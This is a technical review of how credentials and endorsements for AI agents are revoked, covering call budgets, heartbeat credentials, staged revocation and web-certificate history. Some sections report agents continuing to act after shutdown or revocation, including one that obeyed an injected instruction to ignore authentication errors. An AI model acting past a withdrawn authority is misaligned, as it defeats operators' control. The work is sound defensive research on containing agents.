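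The prediction for check-on-use is also less exact than Parakhin reports. The formula multiplies the agent's speed by the sum of the network delay and the interval between checks. With the scenario's delay of five ticks, the result is 2,800. Parakhin used a delay of one tick, which gives the observed 2,400. So the simulator seems to answer checks faster than it delivers notices.

This may also explain an odd result in another scenario, where a monitoring program revokes an agent's credential after a sudden burst of activity. Check-on-use allowed 10.8 unauthorised calls on average and immediate notice allowed 108, because the notices took ten ticks to arrive while the checks detected the revocation in about two. In the same scenario, a budget of 100 calls allowed 16.0 unauthorised calls and a lease allowed 2,950.8, about 184 times as many. But the lease was for 3,000 ticks and the simulation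 lasted only 300, so no lease could expire.

Budgets had no advantage in the third scenario, a chain of payment agents at a bank, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. After the revocation, the agents made 32.3 calls on average with budgets of 60 calls and 29.9 with leases of 120 ticks. Similar results are expected, since an agent at that speed takes about 120 ticks to make 60 calls.

For an agent that makes calls at a steady rate $v$, a budget of $n$ calls limits it about as much as a token lasting $n/v$. The invoice agent makes 20 calls a minute, so a five-minute token and a budget of 100 calls set the same limit. The budget helps when the rate is unpredictable. If the agent suddenly made 2,000 calls a minute, the token would allow 10,000 calls, while the budget would still allow only 100.

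A call budget without an expiry time is a bad idea for slow agents, because an agent that reads ten invoices a week could use a withdrawn 50-call credential for five weeks. Parakhin recommends that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials, but it would be simpler to use both limits. The number of calls after withdrawal is then at most the smaller of $n$ and $vT$, where $n$ is the call budget, $v$ is the agent's call rate and $T$ is the credential's lifetime.

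### What call budgets cost and who counts the calls

An agent with a smaller budget has to contact the authority more often. With a budget of 50, the invoice agent would need a new budget every two and a half minutes, or 576 times a day. A budget of 10 would cut the limit to 10 calls but require 2,880 renewals a day.

Parakhin calculates the overhead as the time one renewal takes, divided by the budget $n$. If a renewal takes one tick, the overhead is 2% for a budget of 50 calls and 10% for a budget of 10. These figures are the share of calls that trigger a renewal, but the share of time lost can be much larger. The simulated sales agent uses up 50 calls in half a tick. If it then waits a full tick for the next 50, it spends two-thirds of its time waiting. It could ask for a new budget early, but it would then hold parts of two budgets, and a revocation at that moment would leave it with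 more than 50 calls.

The proof also assumes an honest count, but in Parakhin's simulation the agent keeps its own counter. A tool gateway would have to keep the count instead, as with a limit on invoices per memory reset.

If an agent uses eight gateways and each allows 50 calls, it can make 400 calls in total. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) avoids this by keeping the budget in one shared ledger. The ledger reserves a place for each call before the call starts, so two gateways can't both use the last place, and a retry reuses its original reservation. An agent that starts a child agent must give the child part of its own budget. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that these reservations keep the total for one task within its budget, however many agents share it. The proof doesn't cover the total across tasks, so an attacker could get around the budget by splitting a large job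 into many small tasks.

A shared ledger removes much of the advantage of budgets, because a gateway that has to contact the ledger before every call could just as easily check whether the credential is still valid. The authority could avoid those queries by giving each of the eight gateways its own allowance of six calls, for a total of 48, but busy gateways would then run out while others still had calls left.

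Limiting the number of calls does not limit the damage from each. An attacker who has 50 payments left can choose the 50 largest, and Parakhin lists this as an open problem. An endorsed agent that has merely become less accurate is easier to plan for. If its error rate has risen from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the expected number of additional errors after withdrawal is at most

$$n(q_1 - q_0)$$

If a customer can tolerate about 20 additional misread invoices and wants to be prepared for an error rate of 20% instead of 5%, the budget should be about 133 invoices. This budget accounts only for errors made after the laboratory decides to withdraw the endorsement.

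### Credentials that need a recent heartbeat

Agents often start other agents, which may keep working after the first one stops. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The assistant begins to introduce security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents hold tokens that are valid for an hour, so they keep changing the code.

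Deochake's remedy is to make each child agent's credential depend on a regular signal from its parent:

1. The parent issues the child a credential that contains a hash of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's identifier.
2. At regular intervals, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current interval.
3. When the child wants to do something, the relying party sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
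4. The relying party checks both signatures, checks that the heartbeat came from the right parent, and rejects it if it is too old.

The relying party needs only the parent's public key and a clock. Nobody has to send a revocation notice, because the heartbeats stop when the operator shuts down the parent. If the parent has a parent of its own, the relying party checks a heartbeat for each level.

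Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and relying parties accept heartbeats up to three intervals old. The parent signs heartbeat number 10 at 100 seconds, and the operator shuts it down immediately afterwards. Relying parties accept that heartbeat until interval 13 ends, at 140 seconds, so the children can continue for 40 seconds. If the shutdown comes just before the next heartbeat is due, at 110 seconds, they have only 30 seconds left. A relying party whose clock is slow will accept the last heartbeat for longer. The general limit is

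$$W \le W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the freshness window (30 seconds here), $\Delta_h$ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and $\epsilon$ is the largest clock error. With an error of one second, the limit is 41 seconds.

The measurements mostly agree with this. Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds for the settings above and 7.8 seconds with two-second heartbeats, against limits without clock error of 40 and 8 seconds. In one test with three levels of agents, the relying party stopped accepting the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass and doesn't explain the extra time, which may only reflect how often the test program retried. Setting the relying party's clock 30 seconds slow stretched the window to 70 seconds.

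### The 90-fold improvement

Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the window 90-fold. This compares their 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour:

$$\frac{3{,}600}{40} = 90 \qquad\qquad \frac{300}{40} = 7.5$$

The second figure is for a five-minute certificate, which Deochake also lists as a baseline. It is the fairer comparison for anyone who already cares about fast revocation, since they probably wouldn't use one-hour tokens.

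Both figures compare worst cases. If shutdowns come at random moments, a token or certificate has on average half its lifetime left, while the last heartbeat has about 35 of its 40 seconds left. The average improvement is therefore about 51-fold over the one-hour token and 4.3-fold over the five-minute certificate.

The comparison with status lists is harder to accept, because Deochake assumes that a relying party cut off from the network keeps accepting agents indefinitely when it can't download a new list. Whether it does depends on how it treats an old list. Under Singla's draft, it would have to stop accepting agents when the list went out of date, after 15 minutes at most. Much of the advantage of heartbeats during a network failure comes from refusing agents when information is missing, which a relying party can also do with a status list.

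Deochake also tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Five of them kept working after Deochake killed their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and the tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The settings allowed a window of up to 20 seconds. At about four calls a second, the recommended 40-second window would allow about 160 calls.

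A chart in the paper compares 175 calls with zero, but the zero excludes calls made before the window closed. It comes from a test in which a malicious instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The agent obeyed and tried ten more calls, all of which the relying party refused. An agent protected only by safety filters on its inputs and outputs completed 20. This is good evidence that the check should be outside the agent, where instructions to the model can't change it.

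Running the checks added only 0.71% to the time for five typical tasks, and heartbeats for 1,000 child agents take about 16 kilobytes a second.

### When a healthy parent loses its connection

A relying party can't tell whether a parent agent has been shut down or has lost its connection. With the recommended settings, a 40-second outage therefore stops every child agent, even if nothing is wrong with them. Deochake accepts this as the safer default but calls it unacceptable for critical work.

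Occasional lost messages matter less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, relying parties wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. A child is normally wrongly refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.01%, so most of the refusals probably came from the start of the simulation, when a child that missed its first heartbeat had no earlier one to use. Real outages are worse than this suggests because they tend to block many consecutive heartbeats for many agents at once.

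Deochake offers three ways to reduce false refusals. A second delivery route doesn't lengthen the window, but it helps only if the two routes rarely fail together. A grace period of $g$ extra intervals does lengthen it:

$$W \le W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon + g\Delta_h$$

Three extra intervals raise the 41-second limit to 71 seconds. The parent can also give its children heartbeats for future intervals in case the connection fails, but the children can use these after a real shutdown too, unless someone tells relying parties to stop trusting the parent's key.

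Heartbeats also don't protect against a thief who copies the parent's signing key, because the thief can then make new heartbeats. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

### Heartbeats for capability endorsements

In Deochake's design, a heartbeat shows that the parent is still running, but not how well the child works. For an endorsement, the laboratory would send the heartbeats instead of the parent, for as long as its test result stands. It would hardly need to send one every ten seconds, and hourly heartbeats with a three-hour freshness window would limit the revocation delay to about four hours.

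The laboratory would also need to let agents make their own private keys, which the freshness check allows. Normally the parent derives its children's private keys from its own, so a laboratory acting as the parent could impersonate every agent it endorses.

The other change concerns withdrawing one endorsement while leaving the rest in force. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that one child. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get a copy from a sibling, and relying parties would accept it. This is a minor problem if the operator wants to stop a whole group of agents, but a serious one if a laboratory has endorsed 40 companies' agents and wants to withdraw one endorsement.

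Separate heartbeats for each agent would fix this. Signing one took 0.05 milliseconds in Deochake's tests, so signing 10,000 would take about half a second of computing time. The heartbeats would then closely resemble ordinary short-lived tokens, except that they would leave the main credential unchanged.

### Six stages of a withdrawal

If a withdrawal works by sending a notice, someone has to decide when it is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this for tool gateways that store an agent's permissions locally. A receiver is a server that accepts revocation notices and forwards them to a group of gateways. The paper divides the process into six stages:

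| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The sender has put a signed notice in a queue that survives a restart |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has set itself to refuse the agent and returned a receipt |
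| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

For a given observation period, the paper's test of completion is

$$\text{complete} \iff C_0 \ \text{ and, for every } g \in G,\ C_4(g) \ \text{ and } \ C_5(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of gateways that might accept the agent. In words, the issuer has recorded the revocation, every gateway on the list enforces it, and nobody has seen a forbidden effect. C1 to C3 are not in the formula because they show only that the notice is on its way.

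Evidence ending at C3 can't show whether a revocation is complete. The proof compares two cases. In both, the issuer sends the same notice, and the receiver confirms and stores it. In the first case, every gateway then gets the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, the link between the receiver and one gateway has failed, so that gateway lets a call through. The records from C0 to C3 are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only those records must give the same answer for both. "Complete" is wrong in the second case, and any other answer fails to identify the first as complete. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from the gateways and their effects, or a stronger assumption, such as that gateways refuse all calls when they lose contact.

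### The 16-host experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang built a test system on 16 cloud servers to show that this can happen with real software. Keycloak, a widely used open-source program for managing logins and access, sent the revocation notices to two receivers. Each receiver served four gateways, which controlled access to a file store and a database. The researchers then blocked only the network path from the second receiver to its gateways.

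The researchers ended the agent's login session and replayed 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. Keycloak's notice reached the second receiver, which confirmed and stored it, but a block kept the notice from reaching that receiver's four gateways. Those gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call created its file or row. The first receiver's gateways refused the other 113. When the researchers removed the block, the second receiver's gateways received the notice, and all eight gateways refused every call.

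The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of 16 servers. The researchers counted the new files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports. In every round, they also ran the system without the fault, and no call got through, so the blocked path was the cause.

The share of calls that got through, 49.78%, follows from the layout. The system assigned the 225 calls to the eight gateways in rotation, so one gateway received 29 and the others received 28 each. The second receiver's four gateways had 28 each, for a total of 112. If the fault had cut off only one of them, the share would have been 28 out of 225, or 12.4%. The researchers calculated the figure of 112 before running the test. It doesn't measure how often such faults occur, and repeating the same arrangement 60 times doesn't change that.

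Retrying the notice would not have helped. Singla's draft, for example, tells the registry to retry if delivery fails, but here delivery succeeded. Keycloak also lets receivers fetch notices themselves, which worked in a separate test for a notice that was still waiting. But once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer keeps it available to fetch. A repair process would have to be triggered by a missing gateway receipt.

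### Agents that choose their own next step

The 225 calls were a fixed list, but a real agent can react when a gateway refuses a call. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran an existing agent from MCPMark, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, with GPT-4.1 mini as its model. The agent attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, the researchers revoked its access after its first tool call.

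| | Gateways enforced the revocation | Receivers stored the notice but gateways did not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

An agent that is refused has little reason to continue, while one that succeeds goes on to the next step of its task, so the numbers 31 and 344 don't measure how much enforcement reduces attempts in general. Many of the 344 calls changed nothing, and in two runs none of the agent's calls after the revocation changed anything. Without enforcement, an agent can do harm, but it won't necessarily do so.

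The agent also performed poorly, completing its task in only four of the 60 runs, which included runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might have made more changes or tried harder to get around a refusal. The test still shows that the gap can appear with an agent that chooses its own actions.

Liu, Yu and Zhang also wrote a monitoring program that collects the evidence and declares a revocation complete only when the formula holds. They tried it on eight cases, one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion would have given seven wrong "complete" verdicts, and treating C4 as completion would have given five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the expected answers used its own definition of completion, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed. The monitor is also slow with many records, taking about ten seconds to store the results of 10,000 calls.

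### Two hypotheses that failed

The researchers set pass marks in advance and reported two failures. The first concerned a design that combined pushed notices with repair through other gateways and a public log. They compared it with nine other mechanisms in a model with 1,000 gateways. When an operator blocked the direct path to 20% of the gateways, the design allowed 0.877 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.549 for gateways that regularly checked a log. It used 8.001 messages per gateway, under the cap of 8.1. With half the direct paths blocked, it allowed only 1.663 outdated calls per gateway but failed because it used 9.501 messages. Checking the log used 6.001 messages per gateway in both cases.

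Whether this failure matters in practice depends on how burdensome each message is. An operator who controls payments might accept 9.5 messages per gateway to avoid almost 49 outdated calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang don't justify the cap of 8.1, but they set it in advance, which kept them from raising it later.

Heartbeats and expiring tokens failed the same comparison, partly because it required an explicit revocation event and records that others could check. A design that revokes by stopping a signal has no such event, so it could not have passed. Heartbeats also exceeded the cap, with 12 messages per gateway. The comparison used simplified models of each design, so it did not test Deochake's program.

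The other failed hypothesis was that a "risk-aware" schedule would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating all targets alike. The schedule had done better than equal treatment in an earlier model, but on recorded runs of MCPMark tasks it did slightly worse on both measures. The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance (0.0875, with a 95% interval from −0.2820 to 0.5341). The earlier advantage may have come from the model's assumptions.

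### Who can tell that an endorsement is no longer in use

When the laboratory withdraws the invoice agent's endorsement, it knows when it changed its status list and perhaps that someone downloaded the new version, but not whether a customer's gateway now refuses the agent. To collect confirmation from gateways, it would need a register of every gateway that relies on the endorsement. Status lists exist partly to keep that information from the laboratory.

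The customer is better placed than the laboratory to check that a withdrawal has taken effect, because it knows its own gateways and can look for new entries by the agent in its accounting system. The laboratory could sensibly report when it published the withdrawal and leave this check to each customer.

Expiry can make receipts unnecessary. If every gateway refuses expired credentials, everyone can tell from the clock when a withdrawn credential must have stopped working. The proof by Liu, Yu and Zhang allows this kind of stronger assumption. The assumption fails if a gateway checks a credential once and keeps using the stored result after the credential expires.

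### Actions already under way

A gateway that refuses all new calls from an agent may not stop work the agent has already passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a job in another company's queue before its operator shuts it down. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit, but the job still runs.

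A small simulation with no outside service tested several ways of stopping such a job. In two runs, the operator only cancelled the task, and in a third, the issuer only stopped granting new authority. The job went through all three times. The job failed in two runs where the service carrying it out had also been told to refuse anything based on the old authority, and in two others involving a restart and an outdated process. Seven runs are very few, but the mechanism is simple enough that the result is believable.

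Some systems leave a similar gap by design. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that issues temporary cloud credentials to carry out approved actions. It issues no new credentials after a revocation, but those already issued can last for 15 minutes. Limits on what each credential can do reduce the possible harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that revocation can't recall information someone has already received, and that a request may have succeeded even if the reply never arrived.

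For the invoice agent, the equivalent is an invoice due on Friday that it misread on Wednesday. If the laboratory withdraws the endorsement on Thursday, the gateway will block the agent from reading more invoices, but the payment system will still send the wrong amount. The customer would have to hold the unpaid invoices that the agent has already entered and have a clerk check them.

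## What web certificates show about revocation at scale

The experiments on slow revocation involved a few dozen servers at most. Websites have used certificates since the 1990s, and researchers have measured what happened when many certificates had to be replaced at once. A web certificate is a statement by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, such as example.com. The authority is the endorser and the visitor's browser is the relying party. Web certificates cover identity, so they don't show how to test a capability, but revoking one involves much the same work as revoking a capability endorsement.

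### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that many web servers used for encryption. An attacker could read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014. Each affected site had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. Without revocation, anyone who had stolen the old key could impersonate the site until the old certificate expired.

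Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many sites did this. They used 28 scans of the public internet from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular domains. Many servers were already patched by the time of testing, so the researchers inferred past vulnerability from the features each server still offered. This method identified 98.1% of the 8,651 servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April.

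The researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, sites had replaced only 26.7% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Of the 36,781 certificates that sites replaced in response to Heartbleed, they revoked only 40%. About 4% of the new certificates used the same key as the old ones, which made the replacement pointless.

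More time would probably not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates still unrevoked after $t$ days:

$$U(t) = 0.830 + 0.179e^{-0.073t}$$

The exponential part halves about every 9.5 days, and the curve levels off at 83%. This extrapolates from three weeks of data, but it suggests that most sites that were going to revoke did so early. If the other sites never revoked, a fifth of the certificates that sites had replaced but not revoked would have stayed valid for two years or more, some until 2020.

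When the researchers downloaded the revocation lists, 95% were less than a day old, so the lists were not the bottleneck. Fewer certificates were revoked on each of the three weekends after the announcement, which suggests that people caused the delay. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, concluded that many administrators had not understood why they should revoke a certificate after replacing it.

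These website owners had a reason to act, because a thief could have impersonated their sites. If the invoice agent starts making more errors, its operator has a reason not to report them, because it could lose the endorsement. A laboratory that waits for operators to request withdrawal should therefore expect an even worse response than in 2014.

### Why browsers accepted certificates they could not check

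Revoking a certificate protects visitors only if their browsers check. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with up to 244 certificate setups. The setups varied in which certificate was revoked, how the browser could find out, and whether the status server answered. The table shows some of the results for a site's own certificate. It leaves out "extended validation" certificates, which authorities issue after stricter identity checks and which some browsers checked for revocation more than others.

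| Browser in 2015 | Checked the site's certificate? | If the status was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 on Windows and OS X | No | Accepted it |
| Firefox 40 | Only by online query | Accepted it |
| Safari 6 to 8 on OS X | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused it |
| Browsers tested on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | No | Accepted it |

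These results are out of date because browsers now behave differently, but the reasoning behind them still matters for agents. If a browser refused every site whose status server was down, users would blame the browser, especially if a rival browser loaded the same page. Browser makers also argued that refusing would make each status server a single point of failure and an attractive target. Liu, Tome and colleagues disagreed, partly because the status servers' answers can be copied to many other servers.

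Accepting certificates in these cases made the check nearly useless against the attack it was meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker normally has to get between the visitor and the real site, for example by controlling a wireless network. From there, the attacker can also block the browser's query to the status server, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* credits this argument to Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security.

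According to Liu, Tome and colleagues, administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation. They therefore revoked few, which gave browser makers little reason to check.

One remedy was for the website to attach a recent signed status answer to its certificate, a method called stapling. The browser then needs no separate query, but an attacker can leave the answer out. A certificate could therefore carry a "Must Staple" mark requiring browsers to reject it if no answer was attached. Few site owners wanted this, perhaps because a fault in their setup could take the site offline. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, reported in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the mark.

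A customer of the invoice agent is better off than a web visitor on a hostile network, because an operator whose endorsement has been withdrawn doesn't usually control the customer's connection to the laboratory. The customer loses that advantage if its gateway gets the status answer from the agent. The gateway then has to refuse the agent whenever the answer is missing or too old.

### DigiCert's 83,267 certificates

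Ten years after Heartbleed, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had to revoke certificates because of its own mistake. DigiCert checks that a customer controls a domain by giving the customer a random value to publish in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, and then looking it up there. In one version of this check, the value has to begin with an underscore. According to DigiCert (2024), one path through the software it began introducing in August 2019 neither added the underscore nor checked for it. A software change in June 2024 fixed the fault before DigiCert knew about it.

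A commenter on Mozilla's public bug tracker explained why the missing underscore mattered. Some services let anyone create a name under the service's own domain but reserve names that begin with an underscore. If DigiCert accepted names without one, a user of such a service might have obtained a certificate for a domain belonging to someone else. This doesn't show that anyone did so, but the chance was much higher than that of a random collision, which DigiCert called practically negligible.

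The industry's rules leave little room for such judgments. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its check of domain control is unreliable. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, an incident report on the same tracker, gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert publishes a preliminary report |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It tells customers that it will revoke within 24 hours |
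| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to delay, until 3 August at the latest |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It has revoked all 83,267 web certificates |

The revocation took about 117 hours from the notice to customers, or 137 from the preliminary report. DigiCert counted the 24-hour deadline from when it had the list of affected certificates, a choice several commenters disputed. It also told customers to allow up to four more hours for revocation lists and status servers to show the change.

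The certificates belonged to 6,807 customers. In an earlier report, Rowley wrote that many organizations in telecommunications, cloud services and healthcare could not replace theirs in time without serious interruptions. A large German telecommunications company added Saturday shifts to replace several thousand, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Some customers mistook the warning email for a phishing attempt. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, though it found that even some with automation could not finish within 24 hours.

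DigiCert also revoked more certificates than necessary, because its system hadn't recorded which values included the underscore. A testing laboratory could make the same mistake by not recording which test set each agent took. If it then found that one set had leaked, it might have to withdraw all its endorsements instead of only the affected ones.

In the discussion under Rowley's report, a member of Chrome's team suggested checking each domain in several independent ways at the start. If one method later proved faulty, the others could still support the certificate. The laboratory could similarly test each agent on two separately prepared sets of invoices, each large enough to support the claim alone. That would double the cost of testing, but a leak of one set would no longer force the laboratory to withdraw every endorsement based on it.

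An earlier mass revocation also fell short. In 2020, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates because of a software bug, but it revoked only 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

### Court orders that block a withdrawal

Alegeus Technologies, the customer that went to court, runs a payment platform for employee health benefits. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), it sued because it had to coordinate the replacement with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally required much more than 24 hours' notice. It also argued that revocation would keep people from their healthcare accounts and that the mistake was DigiCert's. The CA/Browser Forum is the body in which authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates. Its presentation *Dealing with Temporary Restraining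 Orders* (2025) notes that the court did not see all the contract documents.

The order concerned only 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those affected. But once DigiCert agreed to delay for some customers, many others began reporting exceptional circumstances. Its staff could not review the requests fast enough, so it postponed revocation for everyone except customers who had finished replacing their certificates. It's unclear how much of this delay the order caused, because DigiCert was already discussing a postponement with browser makers before the court issued it.

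*Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation* (Palmer, 2025) suggested two ways to prevent a repeat. The revocation deadline could be so short that nobody could get a court order in time, or browsers could automatically stop trusting any authority that missed it. Palmer acknowledged that both would have serious drawbacks. Another participant in the discussion objected that it would be unethical to make people choose between obeying a court and keeping their business. A third asked whether a court could forbid the authority to publish its next revocation list.

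Palmer replied to the last point that an order to do something is very different from an order to refrain. The difference matters when choosing between certificates and short-lived tokens, because a laboratory has to act to withdraw a six-month certificate, and a court can temporarily forbid that. The laboratory can withdraw a five-minute token just by not signing new ones. To prevent this, an operator would need an order forcing the laboratory to keep vouching for an agent it no longer believes in. Such an order is probably harder to get, though not impossible, and the difficulty is likely to vary by country. A contract that clearly allows withdrawal without notice would help with either form.

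### When the endorser loses trust

Browser makers enforce the rules by deciding which authorities their browsers trust. If they remove an authority, its certificates stop working even for sites that did nothing wrong.

The best-known case is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. Revoking only the fraudulent certificates would not have been enough, because the intruder had controlled the issuing systems and DigiNotar had no reliable record of what they had signed. DigiNotar's customers included the Dutch government, which had to replace certificates on public websites quickly even though its own keys were safe. The company went bankrupt within weeks of the break-in becoming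 public.

In 2024, Chrome removed another authority, Entrust, for "a pattern of compliance failures", many of them failures to revoke certificates on time. This removal was less disruptive because Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates from before a cutoff date, so most sites could switch to another authority when their certificates came up for renewal.

A cutoff date works when an endorser has become unreliable but its older statements are probably sound. It doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because the thief can backdate new certificates. Chrome could rely on public logs that record when authorities issue certificates. Someone judging a testing laboratory would need a similar independent record, which most of the designs for agent endorsements don't include.

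A cutoff also makes sense only if the old tests were good. If the laboratory had scored its tests carelessly for years, its older endorsements would be no better than its recent ones. All the operators would then need another laboratory to test their agents, and the remaining laboratories might not have the capacity.

### The end of status queries and the move to shorter lifetimes

The web has since moved away from asking authorities about individual certificates. Let's Encrypt turned off its online status service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each query told Let's Encrypt which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a court could have compelled it to keep that information.

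At its busiest, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second. A delivery network answered most of them from stored copies, and about 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. If 45,000 agents each sent 20 live queries a minute, they would also generate 15,000 queries a second.

Let's Encrypt also stopped putting the service's address in new certificates more than 90 days before shutting the service down, so every certificate that contained the address had expired by then. This could be done within a few months because the certificates had short lifetimes.

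Lifetimes are now getting shorter across the web. In 2025, the CA/Browser Forum adopted a timetable for the longest permitted lifetime of a certificate and the longest time an authority may reuse a check of domain control:

| From | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
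| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Let's Encrypt is moving faster. De Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* puts the number of websites affected at 700 million. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. A reply in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a thread on its user forum, explains that these are optional. The 24-hour revocation rule doesn't apply to such short-lived certificates, because they expire soon enough anyway.

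If certificates had been limited to 47 days, every certificate exposed by Heartbleed would have expired by 24 May 2014, even if its owner did nothing. But expiry removes the danger only if the replacement has a new key. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key, and software that renews certificates automatically can reuse it every 47 days.

### Compressed revocation sets

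Browser makers also found ways to check for revocations without contacting the authority. The browser downloads a list in advance and checks certificates against it on the user's device, so the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and an attacker can't block it when the user connects to a site. An attacker could still block updates to the list, but would usually have to do so for longer.

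Size limits how many revocations a browser's list can include. Chrome's early list, which had a limit of 250 KB, contained 41,105 of the 11,461,935 revocations that Liu, Tome and colleagues found, or less than 0.4%. That percentage is a slightly unfair measure, because Google meant the list to cover only the most important revocations. But even for the top 1,000 domains, it contained only 41 of 392 revocations.

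Liu, Tome and colleagues suggested using a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an item in a set but sometimes wrongly reports one that isn't there. For a false-alarm rate $f$, it needs about

$$1.44\log_2(1/f)$$

bits per item. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that is 9.6 bits, so 250 KB could hold about 200,000 revocations. Chrome's list had at most 24,904 entries at any one time during the study.

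On its own, such a filter would wrongly flag one valid certificate in a hundred. Public logs solve this by giving the filter's builder a nearly complete list of the certificates in use, so the builder can test all the valid ones against the filter. The valid certificates it wrongly flags go into a second filter, the second filter's mistakes go into a third, and so on until none remain. Firefox began using a compressed set of this general kind, called CRLite, on desktop computers in 2025.

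A single laboratory doesn't need this, because a status list with one bit per endorsement is already small. Combining the lists of many laboratories would be more useful, because a small laboratory's own list gives customers little privacy. If customers downloaded a combined set from an intermediary, the laboratory would learn nothing about them. Someone would have to run that service, however, and while browser users get updates from the browser's maker, a company's tool gateway may have no equivalent. When Let's Encrypt first announced its plan in *Intent to End OCSP Service* (Aas, 2024), it warned that the change might affect some software other than browsers.

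### Replacing a signature algorithm

A mass replacement could also become necessary if someone found a way to forge signatures made with a widely used algorithm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now in use online while testing models it has not released. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program would not remove them. The companies have not named the algorithms, and they do not say in the statement whether any are used for signatures. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

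Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) announced that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the US government's call for a faster switch.

If attackers could forge signatures made with the laboratory's algorithm, revoking its endorsements one by one would not help, because a forger could invent an endorsement with a serial number that was not on any list. If the laboratory signed its status list with the same algorithm, the forger could fake the list too. The laboratory would have to sign everything again with a different algorithm and give customers the new public key through a channel that didn't depend on the old one. Agents that used the affected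 algorithm to answer challenges would also need new keys.

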